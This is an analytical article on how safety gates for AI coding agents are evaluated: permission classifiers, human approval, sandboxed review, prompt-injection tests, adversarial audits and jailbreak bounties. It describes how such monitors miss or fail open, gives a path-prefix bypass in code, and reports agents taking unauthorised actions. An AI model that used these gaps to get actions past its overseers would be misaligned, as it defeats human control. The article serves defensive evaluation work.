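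A classifier as the backstop does much better here, but like H, it is vulnerable to bypasses. Suppose a fifth of attempts use a form that gets past both L's denylist and the classifier. L would hold 36 dangerous commands, and the classifier would let through all 20 that use the bypass and about two of the rest. That makes 22, only slightly better than H's 24. With a human reviewer instead, 31 of the 36 would run at the rate in Anthropic's study. At Yan's rate, about 15 would run, fewer than with either the classifier or H. The case for a human backstop therefore depends on keeping the reviewer as alert as Yan's participants, which in practice means sending the reviewer very few commands.

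In the example with 100,000 commands, having a person review what the second stage releases would mean about 8,100 prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands. A reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate would stop one or two of those ten, which is a reason Anthropic might not want such a review.

OpenAI reduces the number of reviews differently. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox that limits what they can reach, and only actions that need to leave the sandbox require approval. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's own use, of which 720 went to review. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted somebody. Instead, a second model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so only three reached a person.

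That reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The second result is weaker than it looks because it treats users' approvals as the correct answer. If users approved requests without checking them, the reviewer counts as correct when it repeats their mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues also found in testing that the reviewer could be misled, and they don't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees.

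### Actions the classifier never sees

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less favourable result for auto mode. The paper introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale files. Each request was ambiguous, and the agent could find both the things the user meant and similar ones it should have left alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, an end-to-end miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

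The classifier isn't responsible for all of those. When the usual program for a task was missing, the agent often edited the project's own records directly, and auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder. The agent wasn't trying to get around the gate. Of these 93 edits, 51 were unauthorised, and all of them went through. The classifier reviewed the other 160 actions and missed 64 of the 91 that were unauthorised (70.3%).

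If a share *u* of dangerous actions never reaches the classifier, and the classifier misses a share *m* of those that do, the end-to-end miss rate is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*.

Here *u* is 51/142, or 36%, and *m* is 70.3%, which gives an overall miss rate of 81%. A perfect classifier would still have left a miss rate of 36%, and one that missed 17% of what it reviewed would have left 47%. The skipped actions also lower the false-block rate. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions that the classifier reviewed, or 31.9%, but only 19.8% of all authorised actions, because the classifier can't block an edit it doesn't review.

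Anthropic's test with planted commands doesn't measure *u*, since a shell command that replaces a permission prompt is the kind of action the classifier normally reviews. AmPermBench may overstate *u*, because its test environments kept their live records in the project folder, where the agent could edit them, and often lacked the program the agent expected. A team that manages servers through files in its project might see a similar *u*, but a team writing a phone app probably wouldn't. The server team can add an ask rule that forces a prompt for edits to important files without affecting other edits.

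The classifier's own 70.3% miss rate is harder to discount, but Ji and colleagues stress that it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They chose requests on the boundary of what the user had authorised, where Anthropic had already found most of the classifier's misses. The classifier also detected commands that affected many things at once more reliably than commands aimed at a single wrong target. It has no access to the list of jobs and their owners, so it can't easily distinguish a command that cancels a colleague's job from one that cancels the user's own.

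Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where safe completions rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. Ji and colleagues ran each request once, with one agent model, and used another model to label the actions. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The results describe auto mode in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

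Nobody has run AmPermBench with human reviewers, so its results don't show whether people or the classifier do better on ambiguous requests. In Manual mode, a person would see most of the file edits as well as the commands. If that person caught 13.6% of all 142 unauthorised actions, they would stop 19, compared with auto mode's 27. A user who knew which jobs were theirs and read each prompt could do far better than either.

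### Commands that don't show their effects

People and models share part of the difficulty because both usually judge a command by its text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless twin. The two tasks in each pair had the same request and command, and differed only in the code the command invoked. A reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell them apart, however careful or well rested.

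Wu and colleagues ran auto mode through Claude Code with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results reflect Anthropic's design more than its deployed product. The harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. They then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, keeping the same agent and reviewing model. Caper runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace without network access, gives the model a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the changes. Harm fell to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked 2.0% of their harmless counterparts, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. On a separate set of 682 more varied tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

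Stricter review of the text couldn't have done this. When Wu and colleagues gave the reviewing model the full conversation but no report, it prevented much of the harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Giving a gate better information can reduce both missed harms and false blocks, which changing its threshold can't do. Auto mode has since moved a little in this direction, as Claude Code now shows the classifier which files have uncommitted changes before a command that could discard unsaved work.

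Caper also has gaps. A program may behave differently the second time it runs. Rolling back a container can't retract messages already sent from it, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network. They didn't test Caper against attackers who knew how it worked. A report of a program's effects might also help human reviewers, since the prompts in the incident reports were uninformative, but the study didn't include human reviewers.

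### Hard denials

For the worst outcomes, an owner can set rules that neither the user nor the classifier's reading of the user's intent can override. In auto mode, the strongest rules, which Anthropic calls hard denials, block a matching action whatever the user has said. Soft denials come next, and either an exception in the settings or a specific request from the user can override them. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" isn't specific enough to authorise overwriting shared history, but asking it to overwrite the history of a named branch is.

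Sending private data outside the trusted systems is a hard denial by default, meaning that the user's consent doesn't override it. To do it anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This removes the classifier's most common error, which is mistaking a vague request for consent.

Hard rules can still miss a forbidden action, because they are written in ordinary language and the classifier has to recognise that the action falls under one of them. "Hard" limits only what can excuse a match, so a data leak that the classifier fails to recognise still goes through. For something that must never happen, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in settings controlled by the company using Claude Code. Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the classifier, and no exception overrides them, but they match only the forms of a command that their author thought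 of.

Administrators can also weaken the hard denials by accident. If they write a new list without the marker for the defaults, it replaces the built-in list, so a rule meant to make the gate stricter can remove the protection against data theft.

### When no verdict arrives

A classifier can also be unavailable, which rarely happens with a user at the keyboard. Auto mode denies any action that gets no verdict, and Anthropic has since added several measures to make these denials less disruptive. The denial message indicates whether retrying could help. If ten responses in a row produce no verdict, Claude Code stops the turn and waits for the user.

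The outcome changes when the conversation is too long for the classifier to review. If Claude Code is sending its own requests to the classifier and can't shorten the conversation, an interactive session shows the user an ordinary permission prompt. Anthropic's testers also did worst in long conversations, so this fallback relies on people when they are least likely to catch a problem. An automated run usually has nobody to ask, so the agent skips the action and continues with other work. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the same now happens when an automated run reaches the limit on repeated blocks, whereas in the March design reaching that limit ended the run.

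One check fails open. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work before the main agent reads its report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work. It also gets reports the classifier has flagged, with only a warning attached. The main agent's later actions still go through the usual review, so a misleading report can't do harm directly, but it can influence what the agent proposes next.

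Frequent outages would revive the original objection, because users whose commands keep failing for no good reason will look for a way around the gate. An expired login could make auto mode deny every action it was supposed to check, until Anthropic fixed the problem. The same thing can still happen on Amazon's cloud service if the customer's account lacks access to the classifier's model. If a session keeps stopping, one remedy in Anthropic's documentation is to leave auto mode and approve the actions by hand.

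## Why a gate can pass its unit tests and still be open

Suppose that an agent may delete files only inside a folder called /workspace. A developer writes a gate that allows a deletion if the text of the path starts with the folder's name:

```python
def allowed(path):
    return path.startswith("/workspace")
```

The developer then writes six unit tests, each of which runs the gate on one path and compares its verdict with the right one.

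| Path to delete | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| /workspace/notes.txt | Allow |
| /workspace/build/log.txt | Allow |
| /workspace/draft 2.txt | Allow |
| /home/ana/photo.jpg | Block |
| /etc/hosts | Block |
| /tmp/workspace/notes.txt | Block |

All six tests pass. They give the gate 100% line coverage and produce both of its possible verdicts. Yet the gate would let the agent delete everything in /workspace-old, a neighbouring folder that might hold the only backup, because that path also starts with "/workspace". This is a bypass because the gate would allow the deletion every time.

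The gate would also let the agent delete /workspace itself, or use a path that starts in /workspace and climbs out again through "..", which stands for the parent folder. Changing the text to "/workspace/", with a slash at the end, would block paths that start with /workspace-old. But a path could still climb out, and the agent could still delete /workspace itself by writing its name with the same slash. A better gate works out where the path really leads, compares whole folder names, and refuses any path it can't resolve:

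```python
from pathlib import Path

ROOT = Path("/workspace").resolve(strict=True)

def path_to_delete(path):
    try:
        real = Path(path).resolve(strict=True)
    except (OSError, RuntimeError, ValueError):
        return None
    return real if ROOT in real.parents else None
```

Resolving a path removes any ".." and follows links, which point to a file elsewhere. The gate then checks whether /workspace is one of the folders that contain the file. A file in /workspace-old no longer passes, because "workspace-old" and "workspace" are different names. If the path doesn't exist or its links form a loop, the gate returns `None` and the deletion tool does nothing.

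The function returns the resolved path because the tool must delete that path, not the one the agent typed. Otherwise, a link in someone's home folder to a file in /workspace would pass the check, and the tool would delete the link from the home folder. The gate also assumes that nobody changes a folder or link between the check and the deletion.

Comparing whole names isn't enough without resolving the path. Python's `is_relative_to` method makes this comparison, but *Explain that `PurePath.is_relative_to()` is purely lexical* (Gale, 2024) added a note to the documentation that the method looks only at text and gives ".." no special treatment.

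The developer wanted the gate to guarantee that, for every path it allows, whatever the tool deletes is inside /workspace. The six tests check only six paths, and all would still pass if the gate mishandled every other path. The argument for the repaired gate covers every path. A resolved path contains no ".." and no links, so the folders it names are the ones that contain the file.

### The same flaw in released software

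Pip, the standard installer for Python packages, had nearly the same flaw from 2019 to 2026. When it unpacks a package, a function called `is_within_directory` should stop files from being written outside the target folder. The function removed ".." from both paths but then compared them character by character. Larson (2026), in *Deprecate confusing APIs like “os.path.commonprefix()”*, traces the mistake to a Python function that compares plain text, even though it is grouped with Python's path-handling tools. Python's documentation had warned about this behavior since 2002.

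Larson's repair, *Use os.path.commonpath() instead of commonprefix()* (2026), changed one function name and added one test case, in which a folder called "childfoo" sits next to one called "child". Pip's tests already included a target inside the parent folder and one outside it. Larson describes the vulnerability as extremely limited, but the faulty check had spread. In 2022 the security company Trellix offered projects a fix for a different flaw in unpacking archives, which contained an almost identical function, apparently copied from pip. More than 61,000 proposed code changes included it.

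Larson examined leading Python packages and found none that used the text-comparing function in a vulnerable way, so most programmers evidently use it safely. Python has still deprecated it as of version 3.15, according to Astral, which makes tools that check Python code.

Coding agents have had the flaw too. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54794 Detail* (2025), Claude Code before version 0.2.111 restricted file access to the working folder by checking whether a path began with that folder's path. To exploit this, an attacker needed a neighbouring folder whose name began with the working folder's name, and a way to get text into the agent's context.

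### Inputs that nobody tries

The "childfoo" test takes a minute to write once somebody has thought of it. But a developer can test only a few of the endless possible inputs, and people tend to choose ordinary ones. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in four language models, which wrote 14,320 test files for 895 complicated Java functions.

About 72% of the files were usable. Where a function took a true-or-false input, those files tested each value about 93% of the time. They tested a missing value in only 34.8% of the places where one was possible, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the analysis couldn't determine the value of 29% of the inputs.

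Shi and colleagues also looked at code that runs only in unusual circumstances. A catch block runs after an error, and a default branch runs when an input matches none of the listed cases. The team emptied these blocks one at a time and reran the tests, which detected the change for 10% of catch blocks and 31% of default branches.

Those are the parts of a gate that determine whether it fails open. In the repaired path gate, the `except` line blocks paths that Python can't resolve. If a later edit made that line return the original path instead, all six of the developer's tests would still pass, because they use only paths that Python can resolve. A gate's tests should therefore include at least one input that makes the check crash, one that makes it time out and one that matches no rule.

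Line coverage can't reveal most of these omissions, because a single test gives the one-line path gate full coverage. Branch coverage, which counts the outcomes of each decision, is stricter but has a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues give the example of a condition that is true if text is missing or empty. One test with empty text and one with ordinary text produce both outcomes, so branch coverage is complete even though nobody has tested missing text.

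Coverage is some evidence of how well tests catch bugs. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) collected the faulty and corrected versions of 318 Java methods that had contained real bugs. Eleven models, some run in two modes for a total of 13 settings, wrote more than 100,000 tests. When the models worked from the corrected version, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across the settings. Within any one model's output, the correlation was typically below 0.2.

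When the models worked from the faulty version, every correlation between coverage and bugs found was weak. Coverage can therefore help a team choose a model to write tests that protect working code from later mistakes, but it is little help in determining whether a new gate is already broken, which its owner needs to know before release.

### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

A test written from faulty code may require the faulty behavior. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a widely used Java library, in which a method should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. The faulty version treats two copies of "abc" as different if the program stores them in different ways. Given the corrected code, a model wrote a test that requires the two to be equal, but given the faulty code, it wrote one that requires them to be different. The second test passes on the faulty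 code and adds to coverage, but it will fail once somebody fixes the bug.

The same could happen with the path gate. Someone who reads `startswith` and wants to record what it does might add a seventh test asserting that the gate allows /workspace-old, which would make the bypass part of the gate's expected behaviour.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this kind of influence hides a fault. Five models wrote solutions to short Python exercises. For each exercise, the team discarded correct solutions and those that failed more than half of the existing tests, then chose the remaining solution whose fault was hardest to catch. Each model then wrote tests both in the conversation where it had produced the faulty code and in a new one where it saw only the exercise description, as if it were writing the tests first.

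A fault counted as found if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution. Tests written after the code found about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone found 25%. All five models did better without the code, by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points.

Line coverage averaged more than 95% for every model under both methods, so it didn't reveal this. Writing more tests didn't solve the problem either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the code and then questioned its own tests, it wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but found fewer faults. Step-by-step reasoning didn't remove the effect, and on one set of exercises even deliberately vague descriptions produced better tests than the code did.

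The likely cause is wrong expected results in the tests. Tests written from the description identified more faults than the others, even though in many cases they triggered the faulty behaviour less often. The other tests must often have triggered the faulty behaviour but not expected the correct result. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected results directly, so this is an inference.

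The exercises were small, and even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, which the team had picked because they were hard to find. Still, the remedy takes little work. A gate's developer can write the tests from the policy before writing the gate, or give the policy to a reviewer who hasn't seen the code.

### Software that works but isn't secure

Independent tests with correct expectations can still miss a bypass if they check only what the software should do. *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, or LSCBench (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), measures how often this happens, using 450 programming tasks built around 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability had three tasks, in which a coding agent had to write a missing function, a whole missing file or a larger missing part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security.

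Two sets of hidden tests then graded the result. Each vulnerability had, on average, about 11 functional tests and about seven security tests, which attacked the running program. The team accepted a pair of test sets only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the corrected code passed both. So, by design, the functional tests for each vulnerability in LSCBench can't detect it.

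Six leading agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks with code that was both functional and secure, at 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol passed the functional tests on about 89% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on less than 25%, so roughly 72% of its working programs were vulnerable.

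The team also ran four of the agents again with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

| Agent | Functional | Functional and secure | Functional, with reminder | Functional and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

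The reminder greatly improved security for three of the four, while the functional results barely changed. Someone looking only at the functional results would not have known that security had improved, or how much was still missing.

These rates are probably much worse than for ordinary code. Every task came from code where real developers had already made a security mistake, and for most of the collection the team favoured vulnerabilities with large, complicated fixes. But a small mistake in a safety gate also has security consequences, so its developer shouldn't expect the rates for ordinary code either.

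Agents did best on tasks where careful coding provides the protection. Without the reminder, the six agents together produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts on memory safety and 24.3% on paths and files. The rate fell to 2.4% where the program had to refuse to contact certain network addresses, and to 0.7% where it had to withhold certain information. In those tasks, security depends on a policy that the instructions don't state. Much of a gate's work depends on such a policy, so the policy should list what the gate must refuse as well as what it should let through.

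Kimi-K3 wrote an import feature along with 33 checks of its own. The feature passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files with a loader that, like pickle, lets a file choose which types of object to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted loader for the same task and passed every test. In other tasks, GLM-5.3 tended to allow by default when the instructions were unclear, and it sometimes wrote a check that no other part of the program called. A unit test would still pass because it calls the check directly, so only a test that sends a request through the whole program can show that the check never runs.

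Security tests alone would be no better. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent that writes nothing passes all of them. Similarly, a gate that blocks everything is sound. LSCBench therefore counts code as a success only if it passes both sets of tests.

### Evaluations that fail open

The tests can stop working, and a missing result is easy to mistake for a good one. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) studied a healthcare practice's software over six months. Coding agents had written it for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. She couldn't inspect the code, so she relied on automated tests, monitors and reviewing agents.

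Several of those checks were falsely reassuring. One audit stopped running without registering a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks were left out of the total. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.

In a hypothetical example, 200 checks should run, 20 of them return nothing, and 171 of the other 180 pass. A report that counts only the 180 checks that returned a result gives a pass rate of 95%. Dividing by all 200 gives 85.5%. If the nine failing checks also crashed, the first rate would rise to 100%, while the second would stay the same.

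A report can avoid this by comparing the results with a separate list of expected checks and counting any missing result as a failure. LSCBench likewise counts missing outcomes as failures. The owner also needs an alarm that goes off when an audit hasn't finished by a set time, since a stopped audit can't raise one.

Ferris and Bonilla relied on two interviews with one operator and on the project's records, so the study doesn't show how common such failures are. The most serious incident they describe is a warning against giving a monitor too much power. It began when a monitor mistook a legitimate long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

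A test can also run without checking anything. Panta, one of the tools that Shi and colleagues tried, failed to produce a real test for 1,073 of 3,580 files and instead wrote placeholders that asserted only that true is true. These placeholders would pass on any code, so a team that counted passing files would count them as successes.

LSCBench's security experts found that many existing tests for its vulnerabilities looked for particular text in the source code instead of running an attack. Some could be passed by adding the right comments. The experts rewrote the tests, then tried them on vulnerable code with the correct fix pasted in as comments, which don't affect how a program runs. They considered any set of security tests that accepted this code unfit for use.

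### Generated inputs and planted faults

Property-based testing replaces hand-picked examples with a rule, called a property, and a supply of inputs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts of such a test the generator and the oracle. The generator produces many inputs, and the oracle decides whether the program's response to each one satisfies the property. For the path gate, the generator produces paths. The oracle can set up a disposable set of folders, let the gate and the deletion tool act on each path, and check that nothing outside /workspace has disappeared.

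The test depends heavily on how the generator builds paths. If it picks each character at random from a set of 40, a path will start with "/workspace" about once in 10 quadrillion tries, so the test will practically never reach the cases that matter. A better generator makes small changes to real folder names. If one path in five leads to a neighbouring folder with a longer name, a run of 100 paths will almost certainly include one. Hypothesis, a popular Python tool for these tests, tries 100 inputs by default and then simplifies any that fail.

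But a developer who never thinks of neighbouring folders may also leave them out of the generator, and then no number of runs will find the bypass. The rule of three has the same limit, because 3,000 clean results apply only to paths from that generator.

An oracle can also be too weak. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting test that checks only whether the output is in order. A function that loses half the list would pass. Similarly, a gate that blocks every deletion satisfies the property about /workspace, so the test must also check that the agent can delete any ordinary file inside the folder.

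Language models can now write useful tests of this kind. Naziri and colleagues used a tool that does this on ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and sent 180 bug reports to the programs' maintainers. Other people had already reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136 reports, maintainers have confirmed 65 and rejected three. For 78% of the tests, the property came from the program's documentation. The description of pip's faulty function also contained a suitable property, that the function returns true if the target is within the directory.

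The reports still need checking. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) tried the approach on 100 Python packages, and 56% of the reports reviewed by hand described a real bug.

Fuzzing also generates inputs in bulk, but usually looks only for crashes. This makes it easier to set up, since a crash is a fault in almost any program. On two compilers, one fuzzer found 23 crashes and another found four. The property-based tool found four more that both fuzzers had missed, so the methods can complement each other. Fuzzing is a good way to find inputs that break a gate's parser, which become bypasses if the gate fails open on errors. But an ordinary fuzzer would miss the fault in the one-line path gate, because the gate returns "allow" for /workspace-old without crashing.

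Differential testing runs two programs that do the same job on the same input and checks whether their results differ. It doesn't need a list of right answers. The two versions of the path gate give different results for /workspace-old, so the test finds the difference as soon as a generator produces that path, although somebody still has to decide which version is right. The method misses mistakes that both programs share. Comparing pip's old check with the one Trellix distributed would have found no difference, because both made the same text comparison.

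Mutation testing checks how well tests catch planted faults. A tool makes many small changes to a program, and the mutation score is the share of those changes that cause at least one test to fail. The path gate's six tests catch the usual changes, such as making the gate always allow, always block or look for unrelated text. The mutation score could therefore be 100% while the gate is still open.

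A more thoughtful change is to add a trailing slash to "/workspace". All six tests still pass, so they can't distinguish the faulty gate from a safer one. Looking for a path that the two versions treat differently reveals the missing test.

Standard tools can also overstate how much tests catch. With PIT, a widely used tool for Java, tests detected 44.5% of the changes made to catch blocks, compared with the 10% that Shi and colleagues found. Part of the gap arises because PIT could change fewer than half of those blocks. Shi and colleagues also did not count a change as detected when a test failed only because the changed program happened to crash.

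The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study used planted faults more directly. She didn't trust a test just because it passed, so she had the original failure recreated to confirm that the test would catch it. For the path gate, that means temporarily restoring the text comparison and checking that the new test for /workspace-old fails. Some omissions are harder to reveal this way, because a tool can alter only code that exists. The one-line gate, for example, has no code for resolving ".." that a tool could alter.

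## Auditing a gate with a separate adversarial reviewer

The tests that a gate's author writes tend to have the same blind spots as the gate. An adversarial audit is a search for bypasses by someone who wrote neither of them. The reviewer may be a colleague, an outside specialist or another language model, and the procedure is much the same for all of them:

1. Give the reviewer the policy and the gate, but not the author's explanation of why the gate works.
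2. Agree in advance on what counts as a bypass.
3. List the kinds of input that the gate can receive, and search each kind.
4. For every bypass found, fix the whole kind of input as well as the example.
5. Add a regression test, which runs after every later change and fails if the bypass returns.
6. Retest the gate on a held-out attack set, which its developers have never seen.
7. Run harmless traffic through the old and new versions and look for new false blocks.

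For the one-line path gate, the reviewer would get the code and the rule that the agent may delete files only inside /workspace. A bypass would be any path that leads outside /workspace and that the gate allows every time. The reviewer might try folders with similar names, paths that don't lead where they appear to, and paths the computer can't resolve. If the reviewer found /workspace-old, the developer should make the gate resolve each path, as the repaired version does, because adding a slash would fix only that example.

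Step 2 prevents arguments about whether a finding counts. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends stating what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers the developer has in mind, and what the developer assumes.

Step 3 works better with a list from outside the project. Ferris and Bonilla compared the healthcare practice's checks with four public sets of security requirements that nobody had consulted while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, which left 15 kinds of problem for a reviewer to look into. Whenever the operator confirmed a failure, she had an agent search for similar ones elsewhere in the code.

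### Keeping the author's reasoning out

Much of the author's explanation is likely to be assurances, such as that another part of the program has already checked the input. A reviewer may simply believe them, which is a reason to withhold the explanation even though it could save time.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how false notes affect language models that look for vulnerabilities in code. The models audited the same pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, with different notes. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

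Telling the reviewer to be sceptical didn't reliably help, and the best wording failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. Using a separate call to check each note and show the reviewer any it refuted recovered 12 points for one model. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been chance. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, which could also have been chance, so withholding them loses little accuracy. However, the notes came from an automated analyser, and a colleague's explanation might have a different effect.

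Other context can also influence a model. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, showed eight models identical code with different surrounding information. On average, the wording of the task shifted their verdicts by 33.2%, an earlier verdict by 23.5% and the author's supposed reputation by 18.4%. The cues changed how readily the models flagged code, but did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. In a simulated attack, reassuring context made a model miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously caught.

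The reviewer should do a first search without seeing the author's name, the description of the change or the result of the last audit. The author can then explain the change, and the reviewer can check each assurance in the explanation as a separate claim.

### Apollo Research's audit of auto mode

In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, describes its pilot audit of the Claude Code classifier. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public.

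Apollo then retested the classifier on a held-out set that Anthropic never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across the held-out and shared sets combined, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Neither company published the number of attacks or the miss rate on the held-out set alone. If that set contained 1,000 attacks and the classifier initially missed 12% of them, the results would look like this:

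| | Caught after the fixes | Missed after the fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| Missed before | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

Some of the 60 newly caught attacks may have been caught by luck, because a classifier's answers can vary from run to run. But if the fixes had done nothing, about as many attacks would have gone from caught to missed. Only 18 did, so luck probably explains a minority of the gain.

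The 18 lost attacks show why a retest should include attacks that the gate already caught. Let *m* be the miss rate before a fix, *g* the share of misses that the fix recovers and *l* the share of catches that it loses. The new miss rate is

*m*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *m*)*l*,

which is an improvement only if *m* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). With *g* at 50% and *l* at 2%, that threshold is about 3.8%. A fix with the same effects would have made a gate that missed only 3% of attacks slightly worse.

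The held-out result is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had seen. It is weaker evidence about attackers who think differently from Apollo, since Apollo supplied both sets. The 7% also doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

Neither company reported whether the fixes caused new false blocks. Better information can reduce both kinds of error, but only a test on harmless commands could show that it did here.

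Some questions Apollo Research raised are about the policy more than the classifier. Should a gate step in when an agent writes a risky change, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it? How specific must a user's permission be? A reviewer can find cases where the policy is unclear, but the owner has to decide how the gate should handle them.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code against prompt injection. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

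By the rule of three, 720 independent attempts without a success give an upper bound on the success rate of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario may all succeed or fail for the same reason. If they always give the same result, the test has only 72 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3/72, or about 4%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the standard correction for grouped results as a sliding scale between these extremes. If repeats of a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the bound is roughly 0.8%, and at 0.5 it is about 2.3%. The correlation can't be estimated when every attempt fails, so there is no way to tell from the results which figure is right.

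The 4% figure is more useful for someone worried about bypasses. Repeating a scenario can expose a random miss, but a bypass works every time, so nine more attempts reveal nothing new. Running 720 different scenarios once each would have used about the same computing time and given a bound of 0.4% on the share that succeed, although writing them would have taken far more work.

The choice of unit matters in other tests too. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran solutions by coding agents under new conditions and found no changed verdicts. In one group, the upper bound on the rate of changed verdicts was 4.95% if the solutions were treated as independent, but 11.29% if only the 25 tasks they came from were treated as independent. The first bound would have risen to 27.17% if 13 solutions that couldn't be evaluated had been counted as failures.

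Another problem is that the attacks rarely worked on these Claude models even without auto mode. With permission checks off, their average success rate was 0.09%, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. If so, at least one model resisted every attack with no gate. The clean result is therefore good evidence about the models and auto mode together, but very weak evidence about auto mode itself. The attacks did work against an OpenAI model in Codex, succeeding 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. Apollo's method of putting dangerous actions directly in front of the classifier is a better test of a gate.

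Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result. Later that month, according to Willison (2026), an outside researcher reported a repeatable attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. This is consistent with both bounds, which apply only to scenarios like the 72 in the test.

### Bounties for general bypasses

A bounty pays outsiders for the bypasses they find. Anthropic has used bounties to test its constitutional classifiers, which stop AI models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first system and thousands of hours of attempts to defeat it. Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that consistently gets past the safeguards on most of a set of forbidden questions.

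In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the 2025 design and three successors, using eight questions for each. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Gate | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
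|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final 2026 version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. The one high-risk bypass took 30 hours to find, and no bypass produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. Four of the 13 bypasses of the older design produced such answers, after an average of 27 hours' work.

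The final version has the lowest rate, but the counts are small. The chance of finding at most one bypass in 198,000 attempts would still be 48% if the final version were only as strong as the two-stage version, and about 12% if it were only as strong as the 2025 design. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, but attackers learn as they go, so these attempts are weaker evidence of improvement than the same number of independent ones would be.

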